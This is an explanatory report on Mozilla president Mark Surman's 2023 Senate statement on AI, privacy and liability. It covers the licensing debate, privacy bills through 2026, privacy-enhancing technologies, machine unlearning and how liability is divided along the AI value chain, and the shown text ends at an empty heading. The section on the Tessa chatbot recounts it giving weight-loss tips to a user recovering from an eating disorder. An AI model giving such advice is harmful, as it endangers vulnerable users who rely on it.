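# Mark Surman's 2023 Statement to the US Senate on AI, Privacy and Liability

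## The Senate forum and Mozilla's submission, 2023 to 2024

*AI Insight Forum* (2023) is a five-page written statement on artificial intelligence (AI), privacy and legal liability. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, submitted it to the United States Senate on 8 November 2023, the day he joined a private meeting of senators and invited experts on the same subjects. The Mozilla Foundation is the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox web browser. Surman ended the statement with four recommendations to Congress:

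1. Encourage openness and transparency in AI, so that outsiders can examine systems and trace responsibility for harm.
2. Distribute liability among the companies that build and deliver an AI system, instead of looking only at the last company in line.
3. Pass a federal privacy law. Surman named the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a 2022 House bill that Mozilla had endorsed and that never became law.
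4. Invest in technologies that protect privacy, with government funding at the centre.

### From data supplier to user

Surman explained the liability problem with the example of a chatbot that gives a user harmful advice about mental health. A longer version of his example introduces most of the debate's terms. A data broker sells records of online conversations to an AI lab, called the developer, which trains a general-purpose language model on them. A mental-health company, called the deployer, then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of counselling texts, and offers the result to the public as a chatbot. A user follows the chatbot's advice and gets worse. This sequence is called the AI value chain. Writers in 2023 often called the developer the "upstream" actor and the deployer the "downstream" actor or "operator".

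If the user sues for negligence, she must show that the lab or the mental-health company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, she does not have to show this, because the defendant is liable however careful it was. Joint and several liability would let her collect her whole loss from either firm, which could then seek a share from the other. Surman did not choose among these rules. He argued that the developer is usually in a much better position to correct faults from the original training, such as bias or a tendency to produce false information, and that the deployer must deal with risks specific to its own field.

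The same chain raises privacy questions. Data minimisation, the rule that a company may collect and use only the personal data its service needs, would limit what the mental-health company could collect from its users. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let a company use data while limiting what the data reveals about individuals. One of Surman's examples is a model that runs on the user's device, so her conversations never reach a third party.

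An AI lab can keep its model on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. A model whose weights are published this way is called open-weight. Open-source AI comes with enough of the weights, code and information about the data for others to study, change and share it, though experts dispute how much is enough.

### The forum of 8 November 2023

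Congress usually takes evidence on a new subject through committee hearings. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, said hearings were not enough for AI and promised a series of "Insight Forums" instead, as Miller reported in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press. He hosted nine private sessions between September and December with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. The four later explained, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, that AI did not fit neatly into any single committee's jurisdiction. They wanted experts to challenge one another candidly while senators moderated. More than 150 experts took part. Critics objected that the first session excluded the press and did not allow senators to ask questions.

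The sixth session began on the afternoon of 8 November. Schumer divided it into an hour on privacy, led by himself and Young, and an hour on liability, led by Heinrich and Rounds (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). Each of the sixteen participants had at most seven and a half minutes to speak, so the written submissions contain far more of the argument than anyone could have made aloud.

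Four of the sixteen came from business or represented it: the heads of the dating company Match Group and of the Consumer Technology Association, the chief scientist of the medical AI company Abridge, and the chairman of the law firm Venable. Five worked for the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Common Sense Media, Color of Change and AI for the People. Three were researchers from the Center for Data Innovation, the Legal Priorities Project and Vanderbilt Law School. The other four represented psychologists, trial lawyers, retail workers and, in Surman's case, Mozilla. No one on the list represented the companies that made the leading general-purpose models, so none of them was there to respond to what Surman had written about dominant firms. Their chief executives had attended the first forum in September.

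Accounts differ slightly on how far the participants agreed. Schumer told reporters that the entire panel wanted comprehensive national privacy rules, although the participants could not point to one bill that would provide them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy*. The senators' summary, published the following year, more cautiously attributes the case for a national standard to "some participants". Surman told Miller that he had expected others to present open-source AI as a threat to national security, and that the lack of division in the room surprised him.

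### Mozilla's interest in the outcome

Surman described Mozilla to the senators as both a non-profit foundation and a technology company. The Foundation owns several businesses, mainly the Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox. In the spring of 2023 Mozilla announced another, a start-up for open-source AI with an initial investment of $30 million (*Introducing Mozilla.ai*, 2023). In *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, Surman and Draief (2023) presented the plan as a way to build trustworthy tools independently of the technology giants. The Foundation also gives money away, and a week before the forum it announced that it had joined nine other philanthropies, with leadership from Vice President Kamala Harris, in a $200 million programme for trustworthy AI (Mozilla Foundation, 2023).

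Mozilla therefore had a commercial stake in the rules Surman was discussing, because light obligations for open-source developers would help Mozilla.ai and an expensive licence would hurt it. Surman mentioned the start-up twice in his statement, as evidence of Mozilla's experience and of its investment in privacy.

Surman warned the Senate about the power of a few large technology companies but did not mention where most of Mozilla's money came from. The Mozilla Foundation's consolidated accounts for 2023 show $494.9 million from royalties and $64.8 million from subscriptions and advertising. The royalties come mainly from search companies that pay for a place in Firefox. Mozilla relied largely on one of them, Google, and gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) criticised that dependence as too heavy. Some of this income reaches the charity itself. Mozilla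 reported that the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities in 2023, more than twice the $7.8 million it raised from donations, grants and government funding.

### The dispute over licensing

On 16 May 2023, six months before the forum, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Others thought it premature, as *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued in the newsletter Understanding AI.

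Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a much fuller case that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but not every author endorsed every claim. They wrote about "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They argued that such models are hard to regulate for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release. Developers have no reliable way to prevent misuse. Capabilities also spread quickly. When Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

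Punishing a company afterwards may be too late for harm on that scale. Anderljung and colleagues therefore discussed requiring a developer to get a licence before deploying a frontier model widely. The developer would have to show that it met set safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. Anderljung and colleagues also considered a licence for development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally while still testing them.

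They thought licensing suited only the highest-risk activities, and that applying it to the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They called open release potentially "an important public good" and wanted tighter controls only for frontier models whose dangers nobody yet knew how to contain. They suggested that governments could subsidise compliance costs for smaller organisations.

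The first page of Surman's statement links to Altman's testimony and to this paper. Surman agreed that AI needed binding rules soon, and he did not ask Congress to exempt small companies or open-source developers from them. But he objected that a restrictive licensing regime would favour the firms already leading, "turning a small number of dominant companies into AI's gatekeepers". He did not explain how. Presumably the tests, audits and security measures required for a licence would cost a start-up far more, relative to its income, than they would cost a company of Microsoft's size, and a volunteer project may have nobody to apply for one. A participant in the second forum, in October, shared the worry, telling VentureBeat that he did not want "five or six companies" to control the technology's future.

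Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that regulators who rely on industry for expertise may drift towards its views. As a remedy, they suggested stronger powers against abuses of market dominance. They also warned that regulators might widen the definition of a dangerous capability over time, which could extend a licence meant for a handful of models to many more.

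The two positions are closer than Surman made them sound. They differ mainly over whether a licence would stay narrow, and over a problem that Surman did not address. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it when a danger comes to light, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Surman wanted every project to meet "minimum criteria of responsible release", but he did not say what the criteria should be or who would check them. His argument about market power is sound, but it leaves open what legislators should do about a dangerous model.

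Altman did not stand by the proposal. When he testified again in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune judged this testimony very different from what he had said in 2023.

### The Joint Statement and the blog post

Mozilla had gathered allies before the forum met. It released its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, in the same week as President Biden's executive order on AI and the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a post from the eve of the forum, Mozilla called that week an important moment in the debate.

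The Joint Statement accepted that people can abuse openly available models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but said that proprietary models have the same weakness and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It described the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent society-wide harm as "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warned that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power and damage competition, and called for investment in openness to support independent research, public accountability and easier entry for new companies.

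The list eventually reached 1,821 names. It includes the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, academic critics of the AI industry such as Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan, and ministers from France and Taiwan. It also includes people from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, companies that released or hosted open models. The statement is less precise because its signatories were so varied. They said they held different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, and their text contains no rule that a legislator could adopt.

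On the day of the forum, Mozilla published a blog post about Surman's appearance. The post repeats the four recommendations from his written statement word for word but adds a paragraph on open-source AI. In it, Mozilla wrote that open-source AI "faces significant threat from speculative fears about its potential misuse" and that abuse "is not a problem of open source AI", arguing that proprietary technology is equally susceptible. This goes further than the previous week's Joint Statement, which began by acknowledging the risks.

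The nearest equivalent in the submission to the senators is a mild remark about "effectively banning open source approaches due to hypothetical future harms". Surman added qualifications that the blog post leaves out. He wrote that open-source developers should work to mitigate the risks of what they release, that some companies use talk of openness to disguise their own interests, and that a large company that releases models as part of its business strategy can bear duties that a small non-profit cannot. The post also omits the passage on licensing. The submission is more careful than the post and a better guide to what Mozilla was asking Congress to do.

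### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

The forums' official product was a 31-page policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its section on privacy and liability has three paragraphs.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group acknowledged that the speed of change and the varying autonomy of AI products make it difficult to assign liability. It encouraged Senate committees to examine whether the law needs new or clearer standards to hold developers and deployers accountable for harm to consumers, and end users accountable for harm they cause. The senators named both parties in Surman's example but did not say how a court should divide a loss between them.

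They were more definite on privacy and supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law", which should cover data minimisation, data security, consumers' rights over their data, consent and disclosure, and data brokers. They did not endorse the ADPPA or any other bill. They also encouraged committees to explore ways to reduce the non-public personal information that AI systems store or use, including "appropriate incentives" for research and development of PETs. The roadmap listed privacy among the research topics that should share in a proposed federal budget of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI.

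The working group put open-source AI under the heading of safeguarding against AI risks, rather than in the privacy and liability section. It encouraged committees to investigate the policy implications of different ways of releasing a model, from closed to fully open-source. Surman had also urged senators to treat openness as a spectrum and to provide incentives for it, but the roadmap contains no such incentives. The roadmap does not propose licensing either. The working group only asked committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation of a model before deployment.

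The working group's proposals did not bind Congress. The group meant to complement the committees, which kept the task of writing legislation, and it described its proposals as areas of consensus that "merit bipartisan consideration". It attached no bill text on privacy or liability and set no date for any. In November 2023, Schumer had told reporters that AI legislation was a matter of "months, not days, not years".

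## The privacy proposals, from the 2022 bill to December 2026

Surman's case for a privacy law begins with the incentive AI developers have to acquire personal data. Large models need vast amounts of training data, and a developer gains an advantage from personal or proprietary data that its rivals cannot get. Surman expected social media companies to collect more from their users, and data brokers to gather more to sell to AI developers. Without common rules, he argued, companies that collected less would fall behind, and firms would compete by weakening privacy in "a race to the bottom".

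Senator Maria Cantwell later gave an example similar to Surman's mental-health chatbot. Opening a hearing in July 2024, she described a non-profit suicide crisis line that had given for-profit affiliates data from people's conversations to train an AI product. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), also contains her account of a Seattle man whose car insurance rose by 21% after data brokers passed on details of his driving, which he had not known his car was recording. That case involved no large model, so large models were not the only cause of the race.

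Surman wanted privacy protection to cover every stage, from data collection through training to leaks after a model's release. Limiting collection does not protect records a company already holds, and a trained model can reveal those records even if the company stores them securely. Besides the federal law and funding for PETs, he asked for interim rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

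### How the ADPPA would have worked

Surman endorsed the ADPPA but did not describe it. Chris Lewis, president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, explained it to the same forum. Its central provision, Section 101, was a data minimisation rule. A company could have collected, used or passed on personal data only as needed to provide what the customer had asked for or to serve one of a list of permitted purposes. In Surman's example, the mental-health company could have used a woman's messages to run the chatbot, but would have had little basis for selling them to an AI lab.

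The bill would also have given people the right to see, correct and delete the data companies held about them. Lewis thought the right to delete was especially useful for AI, because it discourages companies from collecting data they should never have had. The civil rights provisions would have prohibited algorithmic bias and confirmed that existing protections apply to new technologies. Companies would have had to assess the impact of their systems and audit them for discrimination.

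Lewis argued that such a law would also help competition. The largest technology companies collect data on their own platforms, while start-ups generally depend on intermediaries. But the law could also hurt competition, because restrictions on passing data between companies might do more harm to a start-up that buys its data than to a platform that collects its own. Lewis said that a privacy law would not fully solve the problem of the platforms' dominance.

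The ADPPA had a larger gap for AI because its definition of personal data left out most publicly available information, including posts on websites open to everyone. Developers get much of their training text from these sites. The bill would therefore have restrained the data broker and the social media company in Surman's argument far more than a developer copying public web pages.

The bill never reached a vote of the full House. The main obstacle was preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The ADPPA would have overridden state privacy laws with some exceptions, and lawmakers from California and other states opposed losing their own rules, according to a privacy lawyer cited in Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026).

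### The bills of 2024 and 2026

Cantwell, a Democrat, and the Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). The bill ran into the same dispute. According to Quinlan, it would have overridden some of the strongest state laws, including Illinois's law on biometric data and Washington's on health data.

The bill faced several other objections at the July 2024 hearing. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, supported a national standard but said the APRA gave the FTC too much power and regulated algorithms "under the guise of civil rights". Morgan Reed, who represented small app developers, objected to an exemption meant to help his members. Because the bill did not cover small businesses, its preemption would not spare them from complying with 19 separate state laws.

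Udbhav Tiwari, Mozilla's director of global product policy, testified at the same hearing. He repeated much of Surman's argument, including the warning about licensing, and made data minimisation central to the policies he wanted. He also asked for stricter rules on anonymising sensitive data, and for existing protections to cover what AI systems infer about a person. In his prepared statement, he called for "binding Federal privacy legislation" but, unlike Surman in his, did not endorse a particular bill. The APRA lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

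House Republicans then wrote their own bill, the SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced in April 2026. It would let people delete and correct their data, and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling that leads to decisions with legal effect. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

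The SECURE Data Act keeps the language of data minimisation but changes the test. Companies could collect what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed. The limit would depend on what the company has written in its privacy policy, whereas under the ADPPA it depended mainly on what the customer had asked for. A company that lists "training AI models" in its policy could argue that it reasonably needs almost any data. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the House subcommittee that the provision was a step back from the earlier bipartisan bills.

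The bill also excludes publicly available information, according to a summary by NAR, the estate agents' trade association. It would preempt state privacy laws, and the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. Individuals would have no right to sue. Although the bill would create a federal privacy law, it is not the kind Surman requested.

The bill has little chance of passing. Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard* (2026) noted that Democrats consider it too friendly to industry and that Republicans have very thin majorities in both chambers. At the end of August, LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) showed eleven sponsors, all Republican, and no action since the bill went to committee in April. In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the likelihood of a comprehensive law passing before the end of the year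 was "vanishingly small". The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

A narrower bill, on children's internet safety, has made more progress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reports that leading House members from both parties agreed in June 2026 on the bill, which includes provisions on privacy and data brokers.

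Meanwhile, states have kept passing privacy laws without Congress. Twenty-two had such laws in force by June 2026, and new ones in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027. Delaware has passed an amendment that will require companies to investigate the third parties they give personal data to, which is close to what Surman wanted for the early part of the value chain. As states add protections, a federal law would have to override more of them, which makes the old dispute harder to settle.

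### The FTC's unfinished rules

Surman asked the FTC to "push forward" its Commercial Surveillance and Data Security rulemaking until Congress acted. The agency had begun the rulemaking in August 2022 by inviting comments on how companies collect, use and sell personal data. The rules would have set standards for whole industries. Without them, the FTC has to pursue companies one at a time for unfair or deceptive conduct.

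The FTC did not finish its proposed rule, which was still pending when the agency's leadership changed, according to a list in the law firm Venable's *Welcome to the New Federal Trade Commission*. The National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's director of consumer protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the rules in preparation. The agency told the Senate that it would address unlawful privacy practices "while promoting data-driven innovation" (FTC, 2026), which is a promise to enforce existing law.

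In August the FTC proposed that companies using personal data to set individual prices must tell customers or risk breaking the law, according to Hong (2026) in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*. The measure would not limit what data companies collect. The FTC appears to have abandoned the wider rulemaking in practice.

### What privacy-enhancing technologies can do

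Public money for privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) was the least controversial of Surman's requests. Daniel Castro and Samir Jain, who disagreed with him on other points, also wanted the government to support PET research, and the Senate's 2024 roadmap encouraged incentives for it.

Surman named several techniques, including on-device processing and secure environments. Firefox already translates web pages on the user's device, so neither Mozilla nor anyone else receives the page's address or contents. Secure environments are isolated areas of a computer's hardware that even the machine's operator cannot normally read, which lets a company process data it cannot inspect.

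Some encryption techniques allow computers to calculate with data they cannot read. In secure multi-party computation, several parties split their data into pieces that mean nothing alone. Suppose several clinics want to know how many patients they have in total without revealing their individual numbers. A clinic with 40 patients could send 1,000 to one computer and −960 to another. Each computer adds up the pieces it receives, and adding the two sums gives the total. Each clinic's number stays hidden from both computers, provided that the two do not share their pieces.

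The last technique is to obscure the data. Its most rigorous form is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that the result depends very little on any one person's data. In AI training, developers add the noise while the model learns. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. Including one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. That limit is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8.

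Jain's example of a model that recommends HIV treatments shows what these numbers mean. An attacker wants to know whether a certain man's records were in the training data, which would reveal that he has HIV. Suppose the attacker initially puts the probability at 1%. Differential privacy guarantees that the model's output can raise this to at most about 1.1% with ε = 0.1, or about 97% with ε = 8. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the worst case, but customers learn very little from a company's claim of "differential privacy" unless it also discloses epsilon.

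The calculation also assumes that the man appears once. If the guarantee applies to single records and he has ten of them, the exponent is ten times as large. Lowering epsilon requires more noise, which generally makes the model less accurate.

Each privacy-enhancing technology (PET) protects certain people at a certain stage. Running a model on one's own device protects the user's prompts, but not the people in the training data, because training ended before the user downloaded the model. A secure environment can hide records from the company that trains on them, but the model may still memorise some. Differential privacy limits memorisation, but does not settle whether the developer should have had the data. PETs therefore cannot replace the law that Surman also wanted, and he did not suggest they could.

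### The dispute over consent

Surman wrote that informed consent and user agency "must remain the core pillar of data collection". Samir Jain (2023), vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the same forum that protection for training data "cannot rely on the outdated model of notice and consent".

Jain gave two reasons against relying on consent. People do not read long privacy policies, so they often agree without knowing what they are agreeing to. And if some groups agree less often than others, a model trained only on willing people's data may be biased. He wanted to make developers responsible instead. He said they should avoid sources full of identifiable information, exclude especially sensitive data such as biometrics, remove names and account numbers automatically, and test whether the finished model reveals private information. He admitted that the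 automatic tools are imperfect and work better in widely used languages.

Mozilla did not change its position. Tiwari told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 that companies should ask for explicit consent before they train AI on personal data, and he listed consent among the ways to achieve data minimisation. Listing it there confuses two protections, because minimisation limits what a company may take even from someone who would click "yes" to anything. Representative Cliff Bentz, a Republican, admitted at the 2026 hearing that he often does this.

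Jain has the better argument about data copied from the web, since a developer cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned on millions of pages for consent. Consent makes more sense for the mental-health company, which can ask its users directly. Jain's point about bias is also uncomfortable, because it supports using data from people who would have refused.

Surman praised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, for requiring a legal basis "such as consent" to obtain personal data for training. Consent is only one possible basis. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, confirmed in its *Opinion 28/2024* that a developer may instead rely on its "legitimate interest". The developer must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's own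 interests and rights do not outweigh it. That balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect and whether they have a real chance to opt out.

Meta relied on legitimate interest in 2025 to train AI on the public posts of adult Europeans, who could object by filling in a form. A court in Cologne refused to stop it that May. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say expressly that developers may use legitimate interest for AI. Europeans thus have more protection than most Americans, but they don't have the prior consent rule that Mozilla recommended to the Senate.

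### Objecting after the model has been trained

Surman asked how people can object "when a model has already and irreversibly been trained on their data". He had no answer, and called comprehensive legislation, FTC enforcement and data rules for AI "the first steps".

Daniel Castro (2023), of the Center for Data Innovation, told the forum that AI raises no fundamentally new privacy concerns, though it may make some existing ones worse. Employers monitored workers and advertisers guessed people's politics long before large models. He compared leaks from AI to early fears about search engines, which exposed credit card numbers that were already on the web, and thought the real problem was that the information was public. He therefore opposed a privacy law specific to AI and wanted a general one that overrides state laws and lets people opt out of data collection.

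Zachary Lipton, chief scientist of the medical AI company Abridge, partly agreed. In *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation* (Lipton, 2023), he described cybersecurity and access control as much larger worries for his company than memorisation. He thought models were less likely to memorise a record when the training dataset was huge and each item was used only a few times. His preferred remedy was to remove patients' identities before training.

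Castro is right about most of the harms he listed, but his comparison with search engines doesn't hold for removing information. A search company can delete one result without affecting the rest, but a language model has no separate entry for each person, because training spreads a document's influence across many parameters. The certain remedy is to retrain the model without the document, which is very expensive for a large model.

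Researchers have therefore looked for methods that take less computation, called machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well the effect lasts. They applied several unlearning methods to language models that had learned particular news articles and books. Then they compressed the models by quantization, a routine step that rounds each parameter to one of a few values to save memory.

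The methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place before compression and 83% after compression to four bits, which rounds each parameter to one of sixteen values. To preserve those abilities, the methods change the parameters very little, so rounding often gives a parameter the same value it would have had without unlearning. The experiment used published texts, and the figures might differ for a single person's details. Still, a developer that tests only the uncompressed model could tell someone that it has removed her data when an ordinary user could recover it from a compressed version.

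According to the Data Protection Board's opinion, European regulators may take the more drastic step of ordering a developer to erase unlawfully used data and, where that is not enough and the measure is proportionate, the model itself. Such an order cannot remove the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded, so the openness Surman recommended makes it harder to honour the objection he wanted to protect.

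## Who should be liable for harm done by AI, 2023 to December 2026

A breach of privacy law can usually be traced to the company that held the data, but harm from a chatbot's advice can have several causes in several companies. Surman told the senators that there is "no straight line from harm to where it originated".

### Tessa, the chatbot behind the example

Surman linked his example of a harmful mental-health chatbot to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023), an article about a chatbot called Tessa.

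University researchers wrote Tessa's conversations as a programme to prevent eating disorders in young women at risk. The programme ran on the platform of X2AI, a chatbot company later renamed Cass. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) described Tessa as rule-based, meaning it selected its replies from scripts the team had written. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a non-profit that helped fund the work, offered Tessa to the public from February 2022.

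Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said that a 2022 upgrade to Tessa added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new replies. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who was recovering from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and received tips on losing weight. NEDA took the chatbot offline within a day of seeing her screenshots, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive replied that Cass never told NEDA about it and that she would not have approved it.

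Neither article names the maker of the generative model, and the dispute is between the company that ran the chatbot and the charity that offered it. Tessa is therefore weak evidence for Surman's view that the original developer is often best placed to fix a fault. The trouble seems to have started when Cass let a scripted programme generate its own replies.

Tessa is better evidence that responsibility is hard to trace. In October 2022 it advised another user to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said that line came from the prewritten script, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the researchers, denied that her team had written it. A reliable record of who had changed the script and when would settle this without anyone needing to understand neural networks.

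The scripts also had faults. When a user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, an early version answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Chan and colleagues reviewed up to 52,129 user comments over six months, found replies like this one, and rewrote them.

### Surman's reasoning

Surman began by separating faults that come from a model's original development, including its tendency to state falsehoods and much of its bias, from those that appear only in use. For example, advice to count calories may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, and a company that chose to serve such people should know that.

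He then argued that the origin of a fault does not determine who should be liable for it, because companies differ in expertise, resources and knowledge of the model. A deployer may be able to filter out some false statements but not remove their cause. Surman concluded that lawmakers should be sceptical of proposals to regulate only the final application.

Surman wanted regulation to support a three-stage process: someone discovers the harm and notifies others, investigators trace its root cause, and a mechanism holds those responsible to account "for fixing or not fixing" it. In the mental-health example, the deployer might report the bad advice to the lab and to a regulator. An investigator could ask the lab's original model the same questions. If it gives the same advice, the fault probably predates the fine-tuning. Finding the cause inside the model is much harder, and he acknowledged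 that this would need technical advances.

Brown (2023) had reached a similar view in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. He noted that small companies serving customers may lack the access or power to fix a problem, and he wanted regulators to require ways of passing information and complaints back to suppliers.

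Surman's process would help repair a system, but it provides nothing for people already harmed. Castro listed compensation and deterrence as the two main purposes of liability, and Surman did not discuss compensation. Much of what Surman called liability is regulation by well-funded agencies with technical staff.

### The rival proposals

Surman had warned against focusing liability on deployers, but Castro favored it because deployers decide how an application affects people. The same language model may power a customer service chatbot and a medical one, and its developer cannot foresee every risk of every use. Castro would judge deployers by whether they took reasonable steps against foreseeable risks, and would penalize the negligent more harshly than those who acted in good faith.

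This works well for the diet advice but badly for a fault that hundreds of deployers inherit from one model. Each deployer would have to guard against the fault separately, while the company best able to remove it would face no claim. Castro could answer that deployers who might have to pay damages would demand better models or buy from someone else, but whether they could do so depends on their bargaining power.

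In *AI Insight Forum – privacy and liability*, Mackenzie Arnold (2023) of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group on law and AI, warned that a few powerful developers could use indemnity clauses, in which a customer promises to cover the developer's losses, to pass liability to smaller firms. Arnold wanted Congress to limit these clauses, while still letting developers indemnify their users, and to establish joint and several liability for harms involving AI.

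Lewis would place liability on developers and on the platforms deploying their models, because sometimes only they can see the model, its training data and its test results. Users would be liable for malicious or negligent use, but not for faults built into the system. He thought whether the developer or the deployer should be liable would depend on the facts, and asked Congress to give judges guidelines.

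Jain would consider what caused the harm and who was best placed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This is close to Surman's view, but Jain also considered the victim, who may not know that a company used AI, let alone how the system worked. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, added that contracts between AI companies could pass liability back and forth in ways victims would struggle to understand.

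Jain's test is fair in principle but expensive to apply, because the victim needs the companies' records to learn which of them could have prevented her injury. Joint and several liability eases this burden by leaving the companies, which have the records, to argue over how much each should pay.

Lipton focused instead on how much control a person keeps. If a chatbot diagnoses a patient and its treatment plan takes effect without a doctor, he thought all liability must rest with those who developed and deployed it. He compared a doctor who consults the chatbot but makes the decision herself to one who uses Google search. Surman's mental-health chatbot is closer to the first case, since users deal with it directly, without a professional. But Lipton did not say how the developer and the deployer should divide the loss.

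### How the rules divide a loss

Suppose a user of the chatbot suffers a $1,000,000 loss. A court finds the developer 60% at fault and the deployer 40%. The developer can pay any judgment, but the deployer has only $100,000.

| Rule | Developer finally pays | Deployer finally pays | Victim collects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the deployer is liable | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Each pays its own share | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
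| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

If each company pays only its own share, the deployer owes $400,000 but can pay only $100,000, so the victim loses $300,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $1,000,000 from the developer. The developer may then claim $400,000 from the deployer, but will recover only $100,000.

Surman's recommendation to "distribute liability equitably" excludes the first rule but is compatible with either of the other two, which differ over whether the victim or the developer should bear the $300,000 that the deployer cannot pay. His view that liability should reflect "how AI is developed and brought to market" perhaps fits separate shares better. Joint and several liability protects the victim better, but it could also make developers reluctant to supply uninsured small companies, which would hurt the start-ups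 Surman wanted to help.

An indemnity clause could change the result again. If the deployer had $1,000,000 and had agreed to cover the developer's losses, it would end up paying everything despite being only 40% at fault. Surman did not mention such clauses.

### Fault, product liability and Section 230

The example also assumes that the court has found both companies at fault, but Surman did not say what standard the court should use. Under a negligence standard, the lab could argue that nobody knows how to completely stop language models from producing false statements, and that it took every reasonable precaution. If the court agreed, the lab would owe nothing. The victim would again collect $100,000, because joint and several liability applies only to parties who are responsible for the harm.

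She could also sue under product liability law, which holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Arnold wanted Congress to clarify that AI systems are products, partly because this body of law applies across the value chain. Shapiro (2023), in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*, argued on behalf of the Consumer Technology Association that courts could handle AI under existing product law, and that Congress should protect innovators from unfounded lawsuits.

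The trial lawyers were surprisingly cautious about product claims. They complained that technology companies wanted to treat every crash of a self-driving car as a product case, which would make it much harder for victims to win than under ordinary motoring law. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects more generally to strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the injury but not the wider benefits that would be lost if companies held back a useful system.

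Surman mentioned neither product liability nor Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Section 230 protects a social network when a user posts a defamatory claim, but a chatbot composes its own sentences, although it draws on other people's writing.

Lewis, Arnold and the trial lawyers all opposed protection for generative AI. Castro wanted Congress to extend Section 230 to some automatically generated content, because search engines might otherwise face lawsuits over AI summaries of web pages that they would not face over extracts. His comparison is reasonable for a faithful summary, but much less so for a chatbot that invents medical advice. If Section 230 covered that advice, it could block many claims against both companies in Surman's example, leaving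 little liability to divide between them. TNW (2026) reported in June that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

### Google's role in Garcia v. Character Technologies

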